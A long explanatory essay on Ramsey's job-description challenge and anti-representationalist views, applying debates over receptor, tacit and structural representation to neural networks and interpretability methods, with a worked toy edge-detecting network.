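# The Job-Description Challenge and Anti-Representationalist Readings of Neural Networks

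## What it means to say that a network represents something

Neuroscientists and AI researchers often explain behaviour by pointing to internal states that stand for things. They say, for example, that some cells in a rat's hippocampus represent places in a maze, and that some patterns of activity in a language model represent the language a text is written in. A representation, in this sense, is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey sharpened the dispute over what this requires with the job-description challenge, a demand to say what a state does that makes it a representation and not just another cause in a chain. Anti-representationalists doubt that many, or any, of these states meet the demand, or doubt that calling a state a representation explains anything.

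The word "representation" has a loose use and a strict one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the loose use, which is normal in machine learning: any way a model encodes data internally counts as a representation, so long as the model can use it. Philosophers of mind usually hold that a state that tracks some condition in the world represents it only if the state also plays the right kind of role in the system. Landau and Keren don't object to the engineering sense, only to arguments that start from it and draw a conclusion that requires the philosophical one.

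### A network small enough to check by hand

An artificial neural network is a set of simple arithmetic steps. Its units, often called neurons, each hold one number, called an activation. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers the other's. Training adjusts the weights. They normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with every input.

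Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle (hidden units) and one output. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of the left and right halves of a tiny image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The network computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The weights in these formulas are +1 and −1, and "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero. An image with a bright left half (0.9) and a dark right half (0.2) gives h₁ = 0.7, h₂ = 0 and an output of 0.7. Its mirror image gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.7 and the same output. A uniform grey image gives zero for h₁, h₂ and the output. The output therefore measures the strength of the edge down the middle, whichever side is brighter.

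The activations of the hidden units together form the hidden state, which for the first image is (0.7, 0). One can plot hidden states as points on a plane, with h₁ along one axis and h₂ along the other. This plane is the network's activation space, and an arrow on it represents a direction. An arrow along an axis corresponds to a single unit, but other directions can be informative too. A hidden state's position along (1, 1) depends on h₁ + h₂, the strength of the edge. Its position along (1, −1) depends on h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₂ and so indicates which side is brighter and by how much.

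A hidden state in a large language model is a vector of thousands of numbers, and much research assumes that directions in the vector space correspond to concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, and the hidden state is their sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. The hidden state for a question in French might then be a vector for "French" plus a vector for "question" plus many others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) explains why researchers turned from single neurons to directions. Some neurons respond to several unrelated properties, which suggested that properties correspond to nearly perpendicular directions, and a layer has room for more of these than it has neurons.

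### Vehicle, content and consumer

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the three parts of a representation. The vehicle is the physical item that carries a content, here the position of the needle. The content is what that position means, such as that the tank is half full. The consumer is whoever or whatever uses the vehicle to do something, here the driver deciding whether to stop for petrol. In a neural network, the candidate vehicles are units, directions and weight matrices, and the consumers are later parts of the network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) defines a "user" as the process or entity that the state feeds into and that performs the task, so a consumer need not be a person. In the edge network, the user is the output unit.

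If the gauge's float sticks, the needle can stay at half while the tank runs dry. The needle is still where the float puts it, so the physics is working normally. The gauge is in error only because the needle's position means that the tank is half full, and it isn't. This is misrepresentation, which occurs when a state has a content that does not fit how things are. Maps can misrepresent in the same way. If a flood carries off a bridge, a map that shows the bridge becomes wrong, even though the ink has not changed.

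Many philosophers treat this capacity for error as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). If a state meant whatever caused it, a needle at half would mean "half full, or float stuck", because a stuck float can also cause that reading. The gauge would then be correct even when the float was stuck and the tank was empty. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who takes a small fox for a cat. On this crude causal theory, her belief has the content "a cat or a small fox is present", so she isn't mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

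One well-known repair, due to Fred Dretske, makes content depend on function. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can misrepresent because it can fail to perform that function. A gauge gets its function from its designers, but it is much less clear where a brain cell or a unit in a trained network would get one. Evolution is the classic answer for brains. Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's proposal that learning and a record of successful use can also supply functions, which would extend the account to artificial systems.

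Tree rings show why the consumer matters. A forester can count them to learn a tree's age, and will get it wrong if droughts or fires left the tree with fewer rings than years. But Martínez (2025) observes in *Mental Representation* that nothing in the tree uses the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. Likewise, information that a researcher extracts from a network may be information only for the researcher. Martínez also separates two easily confused questions: what makes a state a representation at all (the status question) and what a given representation is about (the content question). Ramsey's challenge is mainly a demand to answer the status question.

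### From an experiment to "the model represents X"

Researchers were looking for meaningful states inside networks long before language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the effort to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges. Others soon found single units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. The study of networks' internal mechanisms is now called mechanistic interpretability, and four of its methods recur in arguments about representation.

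- Probing trains a small separate model to predict some property of the input from the network's activations.
- Ablation removes a unit, or the part of a hidden state that lies along some direction, and measures what changes in the output. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies the directional kind to image models, with an adjustable strength.
- Activation patching runs the network on one input while substituting activations recorded on another. If the substitution brings back the behaviour of the recorded run, *Negative Before Positive* (2026) counts that layer as causally important.
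- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, often the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, to shift the output in a chosen way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as a test of whether a state influences behaviour or merely correlates with it.

The edge network is simple enough to work through the three interventions on paper.

| What the researcher does | Hidden state | Output |
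|---|---|---|
| Nothing (bright-left image) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 |
| Ablates direction (1, −1) | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.7 |
| Ablates direction (1, 1) | (0.35, −0.35) | 0 |
| Patches h₁ from the bright-left image into the run on a grey image | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 |
| Steers the run on a grey image by adding (0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.7 |

A probe on this network could predict without error which side of the image is brighter, because the direction (1, −1) carries exactly that information. Yet ablating the direction leaves the output unchanged, so the output does not depend on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that an accurate probe does not show that later computations use what the probe found. Steering makes the network output a strong edge for a blank image. On its own, this result shows only that changing the hidden state changed the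 output, not that steering induced a misrepresentation.

Reports of such experiments often go beyond the results. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the probes often picked up properties that correlated with truth in the training data but did not generalise well to other contexts. They also objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour appropriate to what is believed. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and shifted activations along the directions their probes had identified, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better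 evidence because it shows that the states affect the output, but saying that "the model represents truth" still adds a claim about the states' content to that causal finding.

The strength of the claim that a network represents something depends on what the speaker means by "represents". Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the middle level, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use. At the highest, the system must actually use the state. Even then, what the state represents can remain disputed. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and mediates the strike at prey, but they still argue over whether its activity means "frog food"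 or "small moving object". In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a 2024 conference, some researchers said their private notion of representation was at a higher level than the one they used in print, and nobody reported the reverse.

The word "feature" makes it easier to slide from correlation to representation, because researchers use it both for a property of the input and for the internal state that responds to that property. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. One of them, by Chris Olah and colleagues, says that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", where features are parts of the network, but also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where features are properties of the image. The remedy is to distinguish the vehicle (the internal state) from its content (what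 it represents). In the earlier example, h₁ is a unit, and a bright-left edge is something in an image. Without this distinction, "the model has a dog-snout feature" can shift from meaning that a unit correlates with snouts to meaning that it represents them, even though no experiment has shown that it does.

### Four theses called anti-representationalism

Opponents of representational talk deny different things. The philosopher Anthony Chemero split anti-representationalism into two theses, one about what exists and the other about explanation. Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, also distinguished claims by their scope (every cognitive system, most of them, or one in particular) and arrived at twenty-four possible positions for and against representationalism. Four claims are enough to follow the arguments about neural networks.

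The boldest claim is that there are no internal representations. Few people apply it to everything. Its best-known argument comes from enactivists, who take cognition to be a matter of embodied action. Steiner notes that the radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny representations only in "basic" cognition, such as perceiving, reaching and grasping. They allow that minds shaped by language and culture can have contents. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* accordingly describes the radical view as holding that cognition is "not always and everywhere" a matter of manipulating contentful representations. The dynamicist argument from the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, also supports the denial, but only for systems that work like the governor.

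A more moderate claim is that representations exist but are far fewer than scientists say. On this view, a map-like state in the hippocampus can count as a representation while a neuron that merely fires in response to edges does not. Ramsey's challenge leads to this view when he applies it to detectors and to the knowledge that a network's weights supposedly store. Another argument for it appeals to causal mediators, which are states through which an input affects an output. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and Ramsey have recently argued that describing neural states as mediators is as useful for explanation and prediction as calling them representations, so calling them representations should require stronger evidence than it does now.

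One can also accept that representations exist but deny that they explain anything. In Steiner's terms, this view combines realism about representations with the advice that scientific models do better without the concept. Dynamical explanations of recurrent networks, whose hidden state feeds back into itself at each step, support this view if equations for how that state changes over time are enough to explain the behaviour. Theories on which a system can compute without representing also support it, because they let us describe the computation fully without mentioning content.

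The last claim is that content is real only relative to an explainer's purposes. Its main support comes from the philosopher Frances Egan. In the precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that the theory proper describes causal and mathematical processes, along with facts about the normal environment, while content belongs to an "intentional gloss" that theorists add for their own purposes. The frog's state may mean fly, food or small dark moving thing, depending on whether the theorist wants to explain the frog's ecological niche, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. On Egan's view, a researcher could still say that h₁ represents a bright-left edge and call some of its activations mistakes, but they would be mistakes only under that gloss.

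## The job-description challenge, premise by premise

Ramsey accepts that some internal states are representations, but he complains in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that researchers kept the word after moving to theories that no longer need it. The book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations with the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the whole sky turned around the Earth, and solid spheres explained why the stars kept their relative positions. Copernicus made the Earth turn instead, so the stars stood still and needed nothing to hold them in place. He kept the spheres anyway, and Kepler found a use for them too. Ramsey thinks that representations helped explain the mind in "classical" theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules, much as in a conventional computer program. He thinks that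 they mostly explain nothing in connectionist theories, which explain the mind with neural networks, or in much of neuroscience.

In the same chapter, Ramsey asks the reader to imagine a theory of some mental capacity that contains no representations. It would presumably describe inner states that respond to particular inputs, and an arrangement of parts that produces the right behaviour. But many researchers hold that a state represents whatever it responds to, and that the arrangement of parts represents the system's know-how. By their standards, the theory is representational after all. Ramsey thinks something has gone badly wrong here, because the claim that minds work by representing was supposed to be a hypothesis that could turn out false.

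### The two questions and the argument

Ramsey's argument depends on separating the status question (what makes a state a representation) from the content question (what it is about). *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011) retells his example of driftwood that washes up on an empty beach in a pattern that happens to trace the way to a nearby lake. The driftwood represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. The pattern may determine what the driftwood would be a map of without making it a map. Similarly, a theory of content can leave the status question unanswered. According to *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026), Ramsey considers the status question "far more pressing".

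His argument runs as follows:

1. Representation is a functional kind. A state is a representation only if it plays a certain role in a system.
2. To play that role, the state must have a content that matters to how the system uses it.
3. An account of the role must be neither so weak that almost everything counts as a representation nor so strong that it takes for granted what it should explain.
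4. Two notions that scientists widely use, the receptor notion and the tacit notion, fail this test.
5. So theories that use only those notions are not representational, whatever their authors call them.

Ramsey supports the first premise with a comparison that Tonneau quotes. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump, and that it works as a pump only by absorbing a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so this structure sounds more like a sponge, and calling it a pump is a mistake about what it does. Ward points out that the premise does not require realism about representations. Someone who doubts that representations really exist can take the challenge to be about what a state must be like for it to be useful to regard it as a representation.

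The second premise rules out content that is present but irrelevant. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates the problem with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings mean something, but their meaning may have nothing to do with why the glass broke. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, finds that the book's argument rests mostly on this requirement, and words it in two ways, as relevance to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. The difference matters because activations and weights produce every effect in a neural network, so content is never an additional cause. If Ramsey required it to be one, no notion of representation would pass. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, does list causal relevance among Ramsey's conditions. But Grush (2008), in *Representation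 Reconsidered*, a review that shares the book's title, reports that Ramsey grants that one could in principle explain any system without mentioning representations. The requirement he can defend is therefore the explanatory one, that calling a state a representation must help us understand something we would otherwise miss.

### Two limits on an acceptable account

Ramsey first requires that an account stay close to the everyday notion of representation. He does not offer a definition, because he suspects there isn't a good one. *Demands on a representational theory* treats representation as a cluster concept, like "game", whose instances share various features though no single feature defines them. Definitions tend to let in too much. The AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey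 replies that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and that what it does next depends on what he has eaten. By Newell's definition, the beer designates his last meal. Ramsey prefers to work out what a supposed representation does in a system and then ask whether we would recognise that as representing, which he admits is a judgment call.

Ramsey uses an imagined "representational theory of diseases" to show why a scientist should care about the everyday notion of representation. The theory's author uses "representation" for ordinary viruses and bacteria. These do explain illness, but as infectious agents, and the theory contains no representations in any sense. People who posit representations also usually assume that they can explain some faulty behaviour as the result of misrepresenting the world. A technical notion that left no room for misrepresentation would not support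 that explanation, however useful it was in other ways.

Ward contrasts Ramsey's tolerance of many notions of representation with his demand for one role that they all share, and the two are in some tension. If nothing unites the cluster of notions, failing a single requirement should not exclude a notion from it. Ramsey can answer that some things still fall outside a cluster, just as digestion is clearly not a game even though "game" has no tidy definition.

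The third premise sets the other limit, a middle course between accounts of representation that are too weak and accounts that are too strong. Some accounts are so weak that they imply a climber's blood represents elevation and a rock knows how to roll down a hill. Tonneau collects these examples from Ramsey. Readers disagree about what makes an account too strong. Egan takes Ramsey to forbid accounts that presuppose abilities such as understanding. For example, an inner map that works only because an inner reader understands it would leave the reader's understanding unexplained. Ward takes the danger to be that an account demands too much, and so excludes states that scientists usefully treat as representations. Egan's reading better fits Ramsey's own wording, that central aspects of representation are "left unexplained". Most of Ramsey's book, however, concerns accounts that are too weak.

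### Four notions of representation

Input-output representation comes from explaining a large task by dividing it into smaller ones. Someone who multiplies 23 by 57 and writes down 1311 starts and ends with numerals, which stand for numbers. A classical theory might explain this by positing a component that adds 57 to a running total 23 times. On the second round, the component takes in one state for the running total (57) and another for the number to be added (57), and produces a state for 114. We can see the component as an adder, and so see how it contributes to multiplication, only if these inner states stand for numbers. Ramsey counts them as genuine representations for this reason, although according to Tonneau he later wonders whether they only seem to play the role of representations.

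Ramsey gives structural representation his firmest approval. Suppose someone writes the names of a large family on a sheet of paper and joins them with arrows for relations such as "married to" and "son of". She can then work out that two people are cousins without being told, because the arrows between the names match the relations between the people. Ramsey argues that a system can use such a match without having a mind. He describes a car with a rudder that runs in a groove of the same shape as the track. As the car moves, the groove turns the rudder and the rudder turns the wheels, so each stretch of groove stands in for a stretch of track. An inner map may match the structure of many things besides its target. According to Tonneau, Ramsey answers that a rat's map represents the maze because the rat is using the map to get through the maze.

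On the receptor notion, a state represents whatever reliably activates it. Neuroscientists use this notion when they say that a cell represents edges because edges make it fire, and connectionists apply it to hidden units. Ramsey concludes that such states are causal mediators, or relays, and that reliable response is too common to amount to representation. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. In a passage that Ward quotes, Ramsey says that if receptors counted as representations, the claim that cognition involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves states triggered by particular conditions.

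Tacit representation is information supposedly held in a system's overall structure, such as a network's weights, rather than in a separate state. A connectionist may say that a network which sorts its inputs correctly has tacit knowledge of the categories. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, rejects this notion too, reaching "a similar verdict". The network is disposed to produce certain outputs, and calling that disposition knowledge explains nothing further. A vase is disposed to break when someone hits it, but it does not represent this fact. According to Grush, the other rejected notion counts something as a representation because certain things reliably cause it, whereas the tacit notion does so because it reliably causes certain things.

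### A return to behaviourism?

Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, explained what animals and people do largely by their history of stimuli and responses. The "cognitive revolution" of the 1950s made inner representations respectable. Ramsey argues that if connectionist theories replace classical ones, psychology will have gone through a "revolution in reverse", because the new theories contain only relays and dispositions. He leaves it to future research to decide which theories are true, although Grush thinks he clearly expects connectionism to prove right. Ramsey thinks connectionists misdescribe some parts of their theories, but he doesn't call the theories false. In Sprevak's summary, he thinks the science could go on much as before without the talk of representation.

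The comparison with behaviourism holds for only some behaviourists. Tonneau points out that Clark Hull allowed inner states to mediate between stimulus and response. In 1930 Hull wrote that an organism acquires an "intimate functional copy" of sequences of events in the world. Tonneau counts this copy as a structural representation, but Ramsey does not. Another tradition, which Tonneau finds in parts of B. F. Skinner's work, explains behaviour by an organism's past interactions with its environment rather than by inner mediators. Because neural networks are full of inner mediators, a psychology built around them would be closer to Hull's than to Skinner's, and even Hull's may have had more room for representation than Ramsey allows.

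### Rupert: must a scientific term answer to its everyday meaning?

Rupert rejects the demand for fidelity to the everyday notion, at least in the strict form he finds in Ramsey. Scientists can stipulate what relation they mean by "indication" or "representation", then see whether models that use it account for the data. They negotiate along the way how far a concept can change before it needs another name, and Rupert finds no general rule for this in the history of science. He also denies that earlier philosophers neglected the status question, since Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others had addressed it. He suspects that Ramsey's real objection is that these philosophers' job descriptions were vaguer than he would like.

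Rupert also offers a reductio of Ramsey's complaint that receptors depend on relations, such as reliable causation, that occur throughout nature. Electrostatic forces also occur throughout nature, and they play a part in DNA transcription. By Ramsey's reasoning, the concepts biologists use to explain transcription would add nothing to the explanation, which is absurd. Ramsey replied, in a personal communication that Rupert reports, that he objects to the role these relations play, not to the relations themselves. He thinks that in the brain they only pass an effect along, as they do in plainly non-representational systems. This is a good reply, because biologists can say what DNA does that other charged molecules do not, namely serve as a template for making RNA. Meeting the job-description challenge requires a similar account of receptors.

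Rupert does try to provide it. He proposes that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

- (a) it belongs to a system whose interacting parts produce intelligent behaviour;
- (b) it helps to guide behaviour concerning the very thing it tracks;
- (c) it has this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors.

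Suppose a unit in a woman's head is active when her acquaintance John is around and helps to produce her greeting when he comes in. One day it leads her to say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. Rupert holds that the unit has misrepresented Tom. A theorist could avoid attributing an error by giving the unit the content "John or Tom", but this would be like overfitting a statistical model, because that content would fit her greetings so far and predict new behaviour poorly.

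Ramsey can object that (a) and (c) concern a unit's surroundings and history more than what it does. If one engineer sets the weights of h₁, the bright-left unit in the edge network, by hand, and another reaches the same weights by backpropagation, the two units will do exactly the same thing in otherwise identical robots. Yet if (c) depends on how a unit acquired its role, only the trained one can be a representation. Condition (b) is harder for him to dismiss because it describes a role. He would have to show that tracking something and guiding behaviour towards it is still only relaying.

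Another of Ramsey's worries has less force against Rupert. *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015) argues against defining cognition by representation, partly because this would undermine representationalism's status as an empirical claim. Rupert leaves that claim open to refutation. He would conclude that human minds contain no mental representations if the best models of intelligent behaviour turned out to use processes that are not distinctive of cognition. He also grants that stipulation has limits, and he expects mental representations to have many of the ordinary features of representations, such as standing in for things and being able to misrepresent them. He and Ramsey disagree more about how exact a job description the everyday notion supplies than about whether that notion matters.

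### Sprevak: receptors inside models

Sprevak uses Ramsey's own distinction to object that reliable response may answer the content question well even if it answers the status question poorly. A cell in the visual cortex might be about edges because edges activate it, and be a representation because it belongs to a model of the scene that the animal uses in dealing with objects. Its activity would then stand in for an edge as a line on a map stands in for a road. Sprevak also argues that a model doesn't have to get its content from shared structure. A crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without matching its structure, and the letters of a car's registration can match those of a dog's name without representing them.

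Ramsey can accept much of this. *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (Ramsey 2016) suggests that some theories philosophers treat as rivals answer different questions and complement each other. He can still insist on evidence that the model exists. A recording that shows a cell firing at edges does not show that the cell belongs to a model, or that the animal uses one.

The concession is a bigger problem for the step from the two rejected notions to conclusions about whole families of theories. Grush argues that kinds of representation do not correspond to kinds of theory in the way Ramsey suggests. Questions about tacit knowledge arise for classical programs too, and some non-classical theories posit inner models. Grush's preferred theory, which comes from control theory, posits a "forward model" or emulator in the brain that simulates the body. So even if the brain is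 a connectionist system, it does not follow that it has no representations, and one has to examine the role each theory gives to its states.

### Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez: was there a U-turn?

The philosophers Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez dispute the claim that psychology is reversing a representational revolution and returning to behaviourism. They challenge both sides of the contrast between old and new theories. Psychology is not returning to behaviourism if connectionist theories are representational, and there was no representational revolution to reverse if classical theories never were.

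For the first possibility, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez use a network that Hinton described in 1986. Hinton trained it on relationships within a family, and it could then infer relationships it had not been trained on. They argue that the relations among its hidden states mirror those among the relatives, so the network contains the same kind of model as the diagram of names and arrows. Ramsey had considered such evidence in his book and objected that grouping hidden states by similarity reveals a scheme of representation only if one has already assumed that the states represent. They reply that he looks at the states one at a time, when he should look at the pattern of relations among them.

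That reply is fair, but the pattern is not enough either, since driftwood can match a route that nobody follows. Likewise, the direction (1, −1) in the edge network tracks which side of the image is brighter, but the output does not depend on it. To show that Hinton's network uses a model of the family, one would have to disturb the relations among its hidden states and find that its inferences go wrong in the corresponding way.

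For the second possibility, they imagine a map that has been cut into squares and reassembled in the wrong order. A secret agent who knows the code can still find her way with it, although the map no longer fits the country in any straightforward sense. They conclude that what counts as fitting depends on a practice of map-reading that people have to learn. Structural representation, the notion Ramsey favours, therefore fails his own job-description challenge because it presupposes a user who understands.

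Ramsey answers with the example of a car in a groove, where nobody reads the groove. The groove's shape explains how the car gets round the bend, and would do so even if nobody had ever learned to read a map. This meets the objection that a match needs someone to understand it. It is less clear whether the groove represents the track or merely steers the car, and Ramsey raises the same question about receptors. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on every notion of internal representation, including the ones Ramsey wants to keep.

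## Detectors and relays

Many claims that a neuron or hidden unit represents something are based on recordings of its activity. A researcher presents many inputs, finds the kind that makes the unit most active, and names the unit after it, such as an edge detector or a face detector. Such a unit is a receptor, and on the receptor notion of representation, it represents whatever regularly and reliably activates it. In the edge network, h₁ is a receptor for images with a brighter left half.

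Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that the receptor notion contributes nothing useful to a theory of cognition. Things outside the brain also respond reliably to particular conditions. Immune cells do, stress raises adrenaline, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and a gun's firing pin moves forward when someone pulls the trigger. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with a tap that has an infrared sensor. The sensor turns the water on when hands appear, which is the job a handle does on an ordinary tap. We can say that the sensor "recognises" hands, but this adds nothing to our understanding of the tap.

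Ramsey objects that "switch" already describes the sensor's job, and "representation" adds nothing to it. He is not objecting that the tap can be explained causally, since he grants that this is true of any system. Colaço (2025), in *On Consistently Assessing Alleged Mnemonic Systems*, challenges that kind of appeal to causal explanation in the debate over whether immune memory is really memory.

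One defence of the word "represents" is that it still helps researchers. A neuron in the visual cortex fires because of light, the retina, and a long series of other neurons. Chirimuuta argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* that saying the neuron represents an edge picks out the cause that matters most for explaining intelligent behaviour, the edge in the world, and lets researchers ignore the steps in between. Chirimuuta leaves open whether neural representations exist. The argument gives researchers a good reason to mention the edge, but "detects an edge" mentions it too, so Ramsey can accept the argument and keep his objection.

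### Dretske's repair

Dretske's account, on which content depends on function, is the best-known attempt to make the receptor notion stricter. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out its two parts:

- A state V indicates a condition T if T is more probable when V occurs than it is overall, or P(T | V) > P(T).
- V represents T if natural selection, learning or a designer recruited V into the system because V indicates T.

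Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* applies the account to a cricket. The ultrasound of a hunting bat makes a neuron called AN2 fire, which makes the cricket steer away. Suppose that a bat is near for 1% of the night, but for 60% of the moments when AN2 fires. The firing then indicates a bat because it raises the probability that one is near from 0.01 to 0.6. Natural selection connected AN2 to the steering because of this correlation, so the firing represents a bat, and the 40% of firings that occur with no bat near are misrepresentations. An earlier version of Dretske's account required P(T | V) to equal 1. By that standard, the firing would indicate only "a bat or something else that sets off AN2", which is the disjunction problem again.

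Dretske also explains how content could matter to behaviour. He calls the bat that is near tonight the triggering cause, which explains why AN2 fires now. He calls the correlation with bats the structuring cause, which explains why firing in AN2 makes a cricket turn at all. Dretske thought that only learned states have content that explains behaviour, because natural selection explains why a trait is common, not why a particular animal has it. Artiga rejects this restriction and counts many innate detectors as full representations. Artificial networks should qualify on either view, since training shapes the individual network whose behaviour we want to explain.

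Ramsey replies that a system can use a state because the state responds reliably, yet not use it as a representation. In an example that Morgan retells, someone plants a tree where its shadow will fall on a certain spot at a certain time of day. The planter exploits the fact that the shadow depends on the sun's position, but wants shade, not information about the sun. Someone who used the tree as a sundial would get information from the same shadow.

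The firing pin is a harder case for Dretske. It indicates a trigger pull, since a pull is far more probable when the pin is forward, and gunmakers include it because its position depends on the trigger's. Facchin adds that the gun becomes less reliable as the pin becomes less "accurate", meaning that its position matches the trigger's less well. But the pin only passes on a push, which makes it a causal mediator, or relay.

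Morgan answers Ramsey with the example of fruit flies, which have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. The flies use these neurons to stay cool, but that doesn't rule out the neurons also informing them about where the heat is. Dretske also required that a representation guide behaviour whose success depends on the thing it indicates. The cricket's escape meets this requirement because its success depends on where the bat is. The requirement excludes the tree, since someone dozing in its shade isn't doing anything about the sun, and probably the firing pin, since a shot is not an attempt to deal with the trigger. It doesn't exclude the thermostat, whose strip guides the furnace in keeping the room at the right temperature. Ramsey has shown that recruitment is not enough for representation, but he has not shown that AN2 is only a relay. Dretske's defenders have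 to either accept thermostats as representational or find another way to exclude them.

### Only in organisms?

*Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists already exclude such cases by applying the receptor notion only to things they see as organisms. On this proposal, a state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes it and the state is part of a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. Seeing something as an organism means attributing goals and behaviours to it, and believing that the behaviours serve the goals and that inner mechanisms produce the behaviours. People easily see frogs this way but not guns, so the frog's visual cells represent flies while the firing pin represents nothing. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans around an MIT laboratory in the 1980s, is a borderline case. People who find it natural to attribute goals to Herbert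 will also find it natural to say that its sensor states represent cans.

The proposal has odd results for artificial networks. An image classifier that only outputs labels has no obvious goals or behaviour, so its hidden units would not qualify as representations. The paper mentions connectionist networks only in passing, as formal objects that researchers presume to be analogous to mechanisms in living things. But machine learning engineers who say that a classifier represents edges or faces don't have any animal in mind, so the proposal does not describe their practice. Installing the same classifier in a robot like Herbert would make its units candidates for representation without changing their computations. A language model is also easier to see as having goals when it books flights for a user than when it completes a sentence.

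These points don't refute the proposal, which concerns when scientists attribute representations, not what representations are. But it therefore doesn't answer Ramsey's question about what the state itself does. Rupert's condition that a representation depend on "distinctively cognitive" processing also concerns more than the state itself, and Facchin finds it too vague. Predictive coding, for example, is now the basis of a popular theory of the brain but began as a way of compressing data.

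### Poldrack: too many images to memorise

In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020) agrees that reliably responding to something is not enough to represent it. Cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, and he calls them "simply receptors". But he argues that anything that behaves intelligently in the world must contain genuine representations, because the alternative, memorisation, is impossible.

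Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph of his cat. It has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of grey, so there are about 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible images of that size. A system that stored the right label for every image would need at least one parameter for each. The image networks he discusses have tens of millions of parameters, yet they correctly label photographs they have never seen. This is possible because the world produces only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and those images have regularities. The values of neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated, a cat is still a cat when it shifts slightly in the frame, and large objects consist of smaller parts. A network whose states reflect these regularities needs far fewer parameters. Poldrack concludes that such states have systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the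 world, and that they meet Ramsey's challenge.

The argument makes a strong case that networks track regularities, but Ramsey already grants that receptors do this. With 256 levels of brightness, the edge network has 65,536 possible inputs and handles them all with six weights. A thermostat handles a vast number of arrangements of air molecules with one metal strip. Neither memorises its inputs, because each responds to only one feature of them. If avoiding memorisation were enough for representation, the thermostat would also count as representational.

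Poldrack also appeals to error. A network can label a picture of a panda a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice. The network might seem to be right if its "gibbon" state meant "gibbon, or altered image that produces this response". Poldrack replies that the output is a mistake because we know the network was trained to label objects correctly. This is convincing for the output, where the training data specify the right answer, but less helpful for hidden units, because the training goal doesn't specify what they should respond to. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this problem with a neuron that fires at pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also at an impersonator. The response to the impersonator could be a mistake, or the neuron could mean "Halle Berry or someone who looks like her".

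Poldrack's best evidence is structural. The early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to more complex ones, much as objects consist of parts. Ramsey accepts structural representation, so he should take this evidence seriously if structural representations really differ from receptors.

### Morgan and Facchin: does the contrast survive?

Morgan argues that any receptor that meets Dretske's conditions is also a structural representation. He starts from the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account of structural representation, which he considers the best. On this account, a structure represents a target if it preserves relations within the target, if causal contact with the target maintains the match, and if the match guides behaviour towards the target. A thermostat's strip meets the first condition. It bends further at higher temperatures,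 so the mapping from temperatures to bends preserves their order, which makes it a homomorphism. A detector with only two states, such as a car's oil light, also preserves structure, though less finely than a fuel gauge does.

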